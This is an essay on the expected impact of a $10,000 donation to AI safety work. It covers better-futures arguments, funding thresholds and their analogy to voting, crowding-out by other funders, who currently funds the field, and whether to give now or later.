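Avoiding catastrophe would not guarantee a good future. Developers mostly train AI to do the tasks people give it, because companies can sell that and can easily collect examples of tasks done well. An AI aligned in this sense might help one user cure a disease and another seize power. It would not automatically prevent wars, end cruelty to animals or decide how people should treat digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences). Alignment would do much more if it meant pursuing the values people would hold after ideal reflection, but little current research has that aim.

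A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of work by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, thinks that if well-intentioned people control aligned AI, they will later take the time to reflect and answer these questions. This may be true, but it depends on well-intentioned people being in control, which technical research does not ensure.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) estimates how much could be lost even if humanity survives. He uses an 80% chance that humanity survives this century, counting any outcome that locks in a future of almost no value as a failure to survive. He supposes that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things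 could go.

If surviving futures are worth 10% of the best feasible future, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% would gain 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making surviving futures as good as the best feasible one, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising their value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

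This is the all-must-hold model with two factors, the chance of survival and the value of the future if we survive. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future, because a surviving future is worth only 10% of the best. Raising the value of surviving futures by one percentage point adds 0.8%, because there is an 80% chance of having one.

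Work on survival may still be the better use of the donor's money. The 72% is the gain from completely solving the problem of improving surviving futures, and a gift might make far more progress on survival. Forethought notes that a single company or foundation can pay for alignment research, while protecting AI systems' rights or governing space would usually require laws and treaties. MacAskill considers this the weakest part of his case, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

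### Is 10% too low?

Some readers objected to the 80% instead. Seth Herd argued in the comments that survival is much less secure, because people who study alignment longest tend to become more pessimistic. Even if the chance of survival were 50%, solving the problem of mediocre futures would still be worth nine times as much as solving survival. The comparison depends more on the 10%. If surviving futures were worth 90% of the best feasible one, and the chance of survival stayed at 80%, solving survival would gain 18% of the best feasible future's value and perfecting those futures only 8%.

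The most natural objection to the 10% is that hardly anyone would give up a "common-sense utopia", in which everyone is happy and free and nature has recovered, for a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* defines one future as twice as good as another if an even gamble between the first and extinction is as good as the second for certain. By that definition, people should accept the trade if a common-sense utopia is worth less than 10% of the best feasible future.

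Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but think it is mistaken. They argue that the value of the future is like a product of many factors, including how many people live, how well they live and how they treat other minds, so getting one badly wrong could lose most of the value. Six factors at 70% each would leave about 12% of it. But this argument has the same problems as any other that multiplies many factors. If a wise society would do well on all the factors and a foolish one badly on all of them, the average value of the future is higher than the product of the factors' averages. MacAskill accepts in the comments that such correlation would help and that a single decision-maker could produce it, though he is torn about centralising power.

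Another objection is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. If the limit is low enough, many happy futures come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that the objection succeeds if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, after subtracting the bad from the good. They reject that kind of limit partly because it has implausible implications for very bad futures. They calculate that if the limit applies to good and bad separately, using even one part in 10²² of resources for bad things could keep a future from being mostly great.

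People might also reach a great future by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. Similarly, a great future could be likely even if very few possible futures are great. Justifying the 10% figure therefore also requires evidence that future people won't discover what is best, won't care about it or won't be able to agree on it, and that evidence is necessarily speculative.

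Even if the 10% figure is right, survival still matters. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse stresses that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the world today. The 10% figure doesn't change the 40 lives in the running example, which are those of people alive now, but it matters to a donor who also counts future generations.

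For that donor, a further problem is that the risk of catastrophe may be correlated with how good the future would be. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% if it survives, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%, the same as before. But if an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The future it saves is therefore worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of what the donor would have assumed.

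Commenters questioned whether danger and bad government are so closely linked. Ben West's estimate of the risk depended largely on technical questions, such as how hard alignment is, that have little to do with how good a surviving future would be. MacAskill replied that if one person's action made the difference, alignment was possible but nobody else had done what was needed, which suggests a badly run world. He seems right about the direction of the effect, but the factor of five comes from invented figures and could easily be much smaller.

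### Treating a matter of degree as success or failure

So far, a gift has counted as decisive if it turns a bad outcome into a good one. If the futures in which humanity survives differ greatly in value, that definition leaves out gifts that make a good future better or worse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In the paper's main example, terrorists with biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would eliminate the risk but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. Under Maxipok, altruists should choose the world government, although it reduces the expected value of the future from 99% of what it could have been to 95%.

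Forethought divides an action's effect into two parts:

**change in expected value = change in chance of survival × old value if humanity survives + new chance of survival × change in value if humanity survives**

For the world government, this is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. For the AI safety gift, suppose the extra work raises the chance of survival by one in 100 million and surviving futures are worth 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The first part is then one billionth of that value. If the work also helped a few companies gain lasting control over everyone else, and this lowered the value of surviving futures by 1.25 billionths of the best feasible future's value, the two parts would cancel out.

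Commenters on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, defend a weaker form of the principle. One suspects that most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would destroy more than 90% of its value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Another points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future. That is a good reason for governments to concentrate on survival, but a donor choosing between two organisations doesn't need anyone's agreement and can count their effects on both survival and values.

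## How a small sum can tip a large outcome

A gift can affect any of these conditions only if it leads someone to do more work, and $10,000 is not enough to employ a researcher for a year. Suppose an AI safety organisation hires one researcher for every $150,000 it receives. Most gifts of $10,000 will not change the number of researchers, but on average one in fifteen will bring the organisation to the next $150,000 and lead it to hire another.

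The effect of a $10,000 gift depends on how much the organisation already has towards the $150,000 it needs for its next hire. If other donors have given $60,000, the gift brings the total to $70,000 and the organisation still can't afford to hire anyone. If they have given $143,000, the same gift lets it hire someone. The gift triggers a hire whenever the other donations total between $140,000 and $150,000, which is a fifteenth of the range from zero to $150,000. A donor with no idea where in that range the organisation stands has a 1-in-15 chance of adding a whole year of research, and otherwise adds none. The expected effect is a fifteenth of a year, the same as if the organisation could buy research by the hour.

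This doesn't change the estimate in the running example that the gift saves 40 lives in expectation. The placeholder figure was a one-in-100-million reduction in risk for $10,000 of extra work. If a year of research costs 15 times as much and removes 15 times the risk, a 1-in-15 chance of paying for it gives the same expected reduction. The other placeholder, a one-in-two chance that the money changes anything, can stay as an allowance for funders who might have paid instead.

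### The chance of crossing a threshold

The same reasoning works for a gift of any size. Call the gift *s*, the total that triggers a hire *T*, and the total from everyone else *X*. The gift makes the difference when *X* falls short of *T* by no more than *s*, so the donor needs the probability that *X* lies in a strip of width *s* just below the threshold. Let *f* be the probability density of *X*, which is the probability per dollar that the total falls at a given point. If the density hardly changes across the strip, then:

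**chance of crossing the threshold ≈ *s* × *f*(*T*)**

In the example, every amount from zero to $150,000 is equally likely, so the density is 1/150,000 per dollar. Multiplying by 10,000 gives 1/15.

An organisation that hires at $150,000, $300,000, $450,000 and so on has many thresholds, so the donor adds up the densities at all of them. Multiplying that sum by the $150,000 gap between thresholds gives roughly the area under the whole density curve, which is always 1. The densities therefore add up to about 1/150,000 for any curve that is smooth and wide compared with the gap. Even if the donor's uncertainty about *X* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of only $75,000 (giving *X* about a two-thirds chance of being within $75,000 of the donor's best guess), the chance of triggering a hire stays within 2% of 1 in 15, wherever the best guess lies.

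### The comparison with voting

Voters face the same problem on a larger scale. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference*, estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, so one person's vote decides the election only if the vote in their state is tied and the state is necessary for a national win. A state is necessary when neither candidate has the required 270 electoral votes without it, as the forecaster pakremp explains in a later replication.

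A week before the election, Gelman and colleagues used state forecasts based on the latest polls to estimate the probability that a candidate would need each state to win, and the probability of a tie there if so. Multiplying the two gave the average voter a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

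The density rule explains why the chance varies so much. In an invented state with 2 million voters, where forecasters expect the favourite to win 51% of the vote with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 110,000. If the state also has a 1% chance of being necessary, a vote there has a 1-in-11-million chance of deciding the presidency. If forecasters instead expect the favourite to win 60%, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 27 billion.

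That last figure depends heavily on the bell curve. Toby Ord's letter, published on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog as *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), derives a lower limit on the chance of a tie from only the number of voters, the underdog's chance of winning and the assumption that the distribution of vote shares has a single peak. If the peak is on the favourite's side, a narrow win for the underdog is more likely than a large one. The underdog's chance of winning is spread over half the possible results, and a near-tie must be at least as likely as the average of these. So if someone gives the underdog a 1% chance because the polls might be badly wrong, the chance of a tie among 2 million voters is at least about 1 in 100 million, some 270 times the bell-curve figure.

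Ord adds that the number of people who benefit from a better president grows with the size of the country, while the chance of deciding the election shrinks in proportion, so the two effects roughly cancel. If the better candidate is worth $100 more to each of 300 million Americans, a 1-in-60-million chance of electing that candidate is worth $500.

Most of the differences between votes and donations help the donor. Unlike a voter, a donor can give twice as much and roughly double the chance of crossing a threshold. An election has one threshold in each state, while a growing organisation has a new one with every hire. A vote for the loser has no further effect on who becomes president, but $10,000 that triggers no hire this year can stay in the bank and bring next year's hire closer. A donor can also ask the organisation how much money it has.

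But unlike a decisive vote, which settles who becomes president, a decisive contribution to a salary only adds a researcher. The 1 in 15 is the chance of adding that researcher, not of deciding the long-run future.

### When a gift does less than the average

Philosophers have argued for more than four decades about whether a person should expect to have the average effect, often using the example of buying chicken. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Twenty-four purchases out of 25 change nothing, and the other causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected number of deaths from one purchase is one. More generally, if *n* people's acts together trigger a harm of size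 *B*, each act has a 1/*n* chance of being the trigger and an expected harm of *B*/*n*. Real supply chains have further thresholds at the wholesaler and the farm, but Kagan thinks this changes little, since rarer triggers have larger effects.

Kagan says the 1-in-25 figure applies only if the customer has no special information. He imagines a light above the counter that stays green until the butcher has sold 24 chickens and then turns yellow. A customer who sees a green light knows that buying a chicken won't affect the order, while one who sees a yellow light knows that it will cause another 25 deaths.

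Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues that people often know their action is very unlikely to cross a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. A customer who reasoned like Kagan's would expect one purchase to cause about one more T-shirt to be printed, but the correct expected number is close to zero because sales are almost certain to stay well below 18,000.

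If sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a T-shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that by the 5,000 extra T-shirts gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 T-shirts. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that the slogan suddenly becomes popular, making any total from 16,000 to 26,000 equally likely, the expected effect is 0.0005 T-shirts, about 8,000 times larger. Budolfson is still right that the expected effect is far below one, but its size depends almost entirely on how likely the customer thinks a surprise is.

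Budolfson thinks real markets resemble Richard's business because they contain buffers. Shops sell unsold meat for dog food, and when prices are bad, ranchers often feed their cattle less instead of keeping fewer. Even a small buffer can absorb one person's purchase if it is reliable. Charities have buffers too. An organisation might have large reserves, a fixed hiring plan for the year, or plenty of money but no suitable candidates.

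Whether a $10,000 gift has its average effect therefore depends on what the donor knows. In the table, the organisation hires each time it raises another $150,000. "Give or take" is the standard deviation of a bell curve, and the last column scales the 40 lives in proportion to the chance of a hire.

| What the donor knows | Chance of triggering a hire | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
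| Nothing about how near the next hire is | 1 in 15 | 40 |
| Other gifts will fall $75,000 short, give or take $75,000 | 1 in 15 | 39 |
| Other gifts will fall $75,000 short, give or take $20,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 0.3 |
| Other gifts will fall $5,000 short, give or take $20,000 | 1 in 5 | 118 |

Kagan is right about the first two donors, and Budolfson is right about the third, who would save more lives by buying nets. The fourth donor, like a customer who sees a yellow light, does about three times better than average. Knowing exactly where the organisation stands lowers the estimated chance of tipping the outcome for most positions and raises it for a few, but the average over all positions is still 1 in 15. A donor who knows that organisations have buffers, but not where this one stands, should therefore use that average. The third donor's figure is too low if the organisation can save the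 money for a later hire.

However, the average effect can itself be close to zero. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Chappell asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through Budolfson's buffers. The seller in Budolfson's example would need roughly 3,000 more customers than usual. If a campaign could recruit only 100, it would be as futile as a single purchase, but if it might recruit anywhere up to 10,000, each recruit would have a reasonable chance of mattering. Chappell concludes that the strongest arguments against acting alone are equally arguments against acting as a group. This is a good answer to the charge that individuals who reason about expected effects will defeat their own shared aims. It doesn't justify a gift to an organisation that cannot use more money, because a thousand such gifts would be wasted too.

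*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* offers a different defence, using the case of a voter in a state where one candidate has well over a 99% chance of winning. The paper distinguishes two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act that would lead to the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the results, even if the act doesn't cause them.

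The two theories disagree about a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the paper takes from the philosopher David Lewis. Two isolated people each choose whether to inform on the other. Informing earns a person $1,000, and each also receives $1 million if the other stays silent. Causal decision theory recommends informing, which pays $1,000 more whatever the other person does. Evidential decision theory recommends silence if the two are more than 50.05% likely to choose alike, because one person's silence is then evidence of the other's.

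Suppose twenty similar donors have $10,000 each, and $200,000 pays for a researcher. If one of them kept the money, the other nineteen would still give $190,000 and the organisation would still hire. Each donor could treat their own decision to give as evidence that the others will give too. That correlation may be a reason to give, but it isn't part of the gift's counterfactual impact, so this estimate excludes it.

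Intuition is a poor guide to which of these situations a donor is in. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people often judged collective action worthwhile but individual action not worthwhile, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits was the same. A donor's feeling that $10,000 is too little to matter may come from this bias rather than from knowledge of the organisation's finances.

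### Does a small gift do its proportional share?

Estimates of how far money can reduce existential risk usually start from very large sums, so a donor has to scale them down. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) do this in *The case for strong longtermism* for an imaginary philanthropist called Shivani. If spending $1 billion makes a collision with an asteroid this century less likely by 1 in 120,000, they reason, a donor with a hundred-thousandth of that sum ($10,000) can make one less likely by 1 in 12 billion. They apply the same scaling to pandemics and AI. The good Shivani could do with malaria nets shrinks in the same proportion, so the better use of $1 billion should also be the better use of $10,000.

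Greaves and MacAskill call this argument naive but "approximately correct". One objection is that individuals cannot buy a small piece of a billion-dollar programme. Greaves and MacAskill answer that several organisations working on these risks accept donations of any size and would expand in response. This is a claim about buffers, and whether it is true could vary by organisation. Shivani can test it by asking what a given organisation would do with $10,000 more.

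Another objection is that large programmes do disproportionately more good than small ones, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this is possible but think diminishing returns are much more likely. Sensible funders pay for the most cost-effective projects first, so later money goes to less cost-effective ones, and researchers have observed diminishing returns in many fields. If so, a small gift does more good per dollar than a large one. Suppose each doubling of spending on AI safety does the same amount of good, and the world already spends $1 billion. The first $10,000 of a second billion would then do 44% more good than the average $10,000 of that billion.

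Increasing returns can be far more severe. If the benefit of a new $1 billion programme grows with the square of its funding, and it receives only $10,000, it produces a ten-billionth of the full benefit instead of a hundred-thousandth. But this assumes that the donor gives first and nobody follows. Once other people have given $500 million, another $10,000 adds about a hundred-thousandth of the full benefit, and at $900 million it adds 1.8 times as much. Shivani should worry about increasing returns mainly when she has good reason to think the total will stay small.

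Greaves and MacAskill also consider the objection that Shivani's chance of success is so low that expected value is the wrong guide. That objection accepts the scaled-down figure but disputes how to use it. Assuming that impact is proportional to the size of a donation seems a reasonable default for a donor who knows little about an organisation's finances, but it is a poor substitute for examining those finances when the organisation has published them.

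### The Center for AI Policy's appeal

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), founded in 2023, lobbied Congress for laws to prevent catastrophes from AI. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a public appeal that CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, to keep its team of ten. It had about $150,000 left and would have to close within 30 days without new funding. Its website accepted donations of up to $10,000.

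A year earlier, the same $10,000 would have done little to speed up hiring. Green-Lowe recalls that in 2024 he needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for the year. In 2025 several major funders declined to support CAIP, and money became the constraint.

Green-Lowe argued that CAIP could not simply shrink. Its two lobbyists already covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees, and they relied on colleagues for policy expertise and contacts with the public. If he was right, CAIP had something close to a single large funding threshold, and a donation that left it short would pay for only a few more days of work. Green-Lowe had an obvious reason to say this, but he also reported that CAIP had tried working without some of these roles and lost credibility with congressional offices.

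The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was unlikely to raise enough to last a year. Its parallel appeal on the funding website Manifund, *Support CAIP's 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk*, lists $545,000 raised in the previous 12 months: $288,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $250,000 from a private donor and $7,000 from smaller gifts. That was about a third of its minimum budget. To last a year, CAIP needed about $1.45 million on top of its reserves. Suppose a donor expected it to raise another $500,000, with a standard deviation of $350,000. If the possible totals followed a bell curve, a $10,000 gift had roughly a 1-in-3,500 chance of completing the $1.45 million, though it made up 1/145 of that sum.

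A smaller total, $133,000, would keep CAIP running for another month. That could matter because CAIP had applied for a grant that the Future of Life Institute would announce in June, just after the money was due to run out. If any total up to $300,000 was equally likely to arrive in time, a $10,000 gift had a 1-in-30 chance of bringing the total up to $133,000. The extra month would matter only if larger grants followed. If the chance of that was one in ten, the gift had a 1-in-300 chance of saving CAIP, more than ten times the estimate for the full year.

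The Manifund project had a funding goal of $400,000, with a minimum of $50,000 for a reduced version. Manifund's *Biosecurity* page shows $100 raised. At least one reader of the main appeal gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight, enough to run CAIP for a little over two days. The reader had worried that CAIP might close anyway and the gift would achieve nothing, and noted that a donation through Manifund would go ahead only if the project reached its minimum.

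CAIP did close after two years for lack of funding, as Kraus announced in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, though new donations might still revive it. The announcement doesn't include the total the appeal raised, so it is impossible to tell how far the $10,000 was from making a difference.

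## What changes once other donors respond

The reader's $10,000 gift to CAIP probably didn't replace anyone else's money, because several large funders had just turned CAIP down. Most donors can't assume this, especially if they give to a well-known research organisation. If a gift replaces a foundation's money, its effect depends on what the foundation does with the money it saves.

The running estimate of 40 lives included a one-in-two chance that the money changed anything. A gift that certainly paid for extra research would therefore save 80 lives in expectation. What the $10,000 achieves depends on where it ends up:

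| What the $10,000 does | Assumption | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for new research now | Nobody else would have paid | 80 |
| Lengthens the organisation's reserves | It pays for research in two years that does 60% as much good | 48 |
| Frees a large funder's money | The funder makes another grant that does half as much good | 40 |
| Frees a large funder's money | The funder buys malaria nets | 2 |
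| Frees a large funder's money | The money stays unspent until it is too late | 0 |

Longer reserves can also turn into replacement, because a foundation that notices them may cut its next grant by $10,000.

Let *r* be the chance that another funder would have filled the gap, and *k* the good that funder does with the freed money, as a fraction of the good the research does. Then:

**lives saved = 80 × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × *k*]**

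If *r* is 70%, 30% of the direct effect remains, which is 24 lives, and the freed money adds 56 × *k* lives. If the freed money does half as much good (*k* = 0.5), the total is 52 lives. If it does as much good (*k* = 1), the total is 80, the same as without replacement.

The same correction applies to the nets. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, also supports global health, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But if a donor bought nets that such a funder would otherwise have bought, the funder would probably support another programme that GiveWell rates about as highly, so *k* is close to 1 and the estimate of two lives barely changes.

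### Who pays for AI safety now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion on track for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts a slightly wider set of grants and compares the main funders:

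| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
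| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **54%** |

These totals are rough because they count some money twice and because the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. The field depends on Moskovitz's fortune more than Coefficient Giving's share suggests, since he also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

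Much more money may come from the founders and employees of AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company matches its employees' gifts of shares. One per cent of the founders' pledge would equal 60% of everything in the 2026 column. But Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) notes that the pledge is not legally binding, according to the offering documents. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of them care more about global health or animals than about the long-run future. OpenAI let current and former employees donate shares in November 2025, after what Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can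 finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes as long internal frustration.

### More money than people to give it away

Coefficient Giving says its main limit is currently staff time. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that a new employee there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that otherwise the money usually stays in an account for another year.

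This shortage lowers both *r* and *k*. An overworked funder is less likely to notice a $10,000 gap and fill it. But if the gift replaces some of the funder's money, that money may go unspent. Suppose there is an even chance that the funder finds another use for it in time, and that this use does half as much good. Then *k* is one quarter, and with *r* still at 70%, the gift saves 38 lives in expectation. That is close enough to the earlier estimate of 40 to keep using it.

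A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that grantmakers were really so scarce, and named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation Coefficient Giving likes may still be short of money, and they mean different things for a small donor:

- The organisation wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving. A gift from someone else is then hard to replace.
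- More money would do good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires of its grants. The gift is again hard to replace, but buys less.
- The organisation found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and nobody has had time to assess them.
- It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal. In this case and the previous one, a gift may do no more than bring the work forward by some months.

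Large funders also avoid some kinds of work, including lobbying. American charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts, known as 501(c)(3)s, may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) group may lobby freely, but donors can't deduct their gifts, and legal restrictions keep most private foundations from giving it much. *Stop donating to AI safety research* claims that the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. The post concludes that individuals should fund lobbying instead of research. For a donor who saves 30 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, a $7,000 gift for lobbying costs as much as a $10,000 gift for research, so lobbying must do about 43% more good per dollar to match research.

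The comments dispute where the funding gap lies. One reader thinks that advocacy charities are short of money too, so what matters is whether a group does research or advocacy, not its tax status. Another points out that Coefficient Giving made more policy grants than the post had counted. Neither correction does much to strengthen the case for funding research organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) shows that some of them are already well funded, and $10,000 would add about 0.03% to FAR.AI's $30 million.

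*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) describes two more opportunities for individuals. Groups that inspect AI companies need money from people without ties to those companies. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, can't accept money from the OpenAI Foundation. Small donors can also start projects that large funders later expand. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, $143,000 launched the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

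Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent its money on something else, so an early donor adds only the improvement over that alternative. Someone who supplied $10,000 of that $143,000 therefore can't claim 7% of the $160 million, or $11 million. Suppose the $10,000 had a 1-in-100 chance of deciding whether Timaeus existed, that Timaeus accounts for $5 million of the later grant, and that this $5 million does 10% more good than Coefficient Giving's next choice. In expectation, the early gift then did as much extra good as another $5,000 given to that next choice. That is a good result, but it leaves out all the early projects that came to nothing.

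No published ranking shows which of these openings is best. Trazzi (2025) asked for one in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, and the people who replied agreed that none existed. Michael Dickens said that anyone making cost-effectiveness estimates would have to invent the most important inputs, and that readers would disagree about them. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, added that the field changes so fast that estimates soon go out of date. Longview Philanthropy does make such estimates, but it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year.

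### Waiting for each other

Replacement gives every funder a reason to let somebody else pay. Suppose two foundations both want a $300,000 project to go ahead, and each values it at 10 units. Each could instead spend its $300,000 on a favourite of its own, worth 4 units to itself and nothing to the other. If both pay for the shared project, the second payment is wasted. The table gives A's result and then B's:

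| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 10, 10 | 10, 14 |
| **A waits** | 14, 10 | 4, 4 |

Each foundation would pay if it knew the other wouldn't, but each does better if the other pays. If neither can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each pays with a probability of 60%. Paying then yields 10 units, and waiting yields 4 units plus a 60% chance of another 10, for the same expected total. Both foundations pay 36% of the time, and both wait 16% of the time, leaving the project with nothing even though either would have paid for it alone.

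The donors do better if they talk to each other and agree to split the cost. Each then spends the other half of its money on its favourite, and both get 12 units. A conditional offer can have the same effect. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new system for distributing grants, on condition that other funders put in $10 million.

Funders can also make mistakes by concluding too readily that a project is bad because nobody else has funded it. This differs from waiting, where a funder thinks the project is good but expects someone else to pay. Suppose half of all applicants deserve money, and a large funder supports 80% of the good ones it investigates and 20% of the others. If it investigated an organisation and rejected it, the probability that the organisation is good drops from 50% to 20%. But if there was only a one-in-ten chance that it investigated at all, the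 lack of a grant lowers the probability that the organisation is good only to 48%.

The mistake grows with three silent funders. A donor who treats their silence as three independent rejections will estimate a 1.5% chance that the organisation is good, when the right figure is 45%. If two of the three stayed silent only because the other did, their silence adds no information. Donors can avoid much of this mistake by asking an organisation who has assessed it and what they decided. An informed refusal still deserves weight, and Muehlhauser says he knows of private information against some groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports.

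### Matching and lotteries

A matched donation is often worth less than twice an ordinary one, because the matching funder might have given the money anyway. Suppose someone matches the $10,000 in full, there is a 40% chance that the match would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and it would have done half as much good there. The match then adds 0.4 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $2,000, so the gift is worth 1.2 times its face value. A conditional offer like Tallinn's has a threshold, and once other donors have met it, further gifts release no more money. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round, which suggests that other donors met the threshold easily.

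In a donor lottery, several people pool their money and draw lots to decide who directs all of it. If ten people put in $10,000 each, each has a one-in-ten chance of directing $100,000, so the expected amount each directs is still $10,000. The winner has a stronger reason to spend weeks on research, and can give to organisations that refuse small donations, such as the lobbying group ControlAI, which has been accepting only donations of $100,000 or more.

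### Giving now or later

A donor can also invest the $10,000 and give it later. The value of waiting, relative to giving now, is the product of three numbers: the growth of the investment, the good a dollar will do later as a fraction of what it does now, and the chance that it won't be too late to matter. Over two years at 7% a year, the money grows by a factor of 1.145. If a dollar then does 70% as much good, and there is an 80% chance that it isn't too late, the product is 0.64, and waiting reduces the 40 lives to about 26.

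The best argument for waiting is that the donor may learn something. If two more years of evidence led the donor to an organisation twice as good, the product would be 1.28 and waiting would be better. But other donors will be learning too, and many will have far more money. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, as assumed earlier, the rise in spending from $566 million to $1,852 million in a year would by itself have cut the good done by an extra dollar by 69%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a larger field also offers more good projects.

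Because so much money is expected, Jeff Kaufman urges donors to give before Anthropic's employees can. Coefficient Giving also thinks a dollar given today is worth more than a dollar given in two years, since organisations need time to hire and make plans.

Fast progress in AI strengthens the case for giving now. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace, the time horizon would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in about 22 months,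 compared with three and a half years at the older pace.

Donations also take time to have an effect. If an organisation takes six months to hire someone, the research takes a year and AI companies need six months to adopt the results, a donation made today takes two years to make a difference. If AI keeps improving at the latest rate METR measured, it will be able to do tasks that take people a year slightly before then. Safety work could still help after that point, and AI may speed up the research too, but a donor who expects such rapid progress should prefer projects that produce results within months.

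Progress could also accelerate. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these estimates well.

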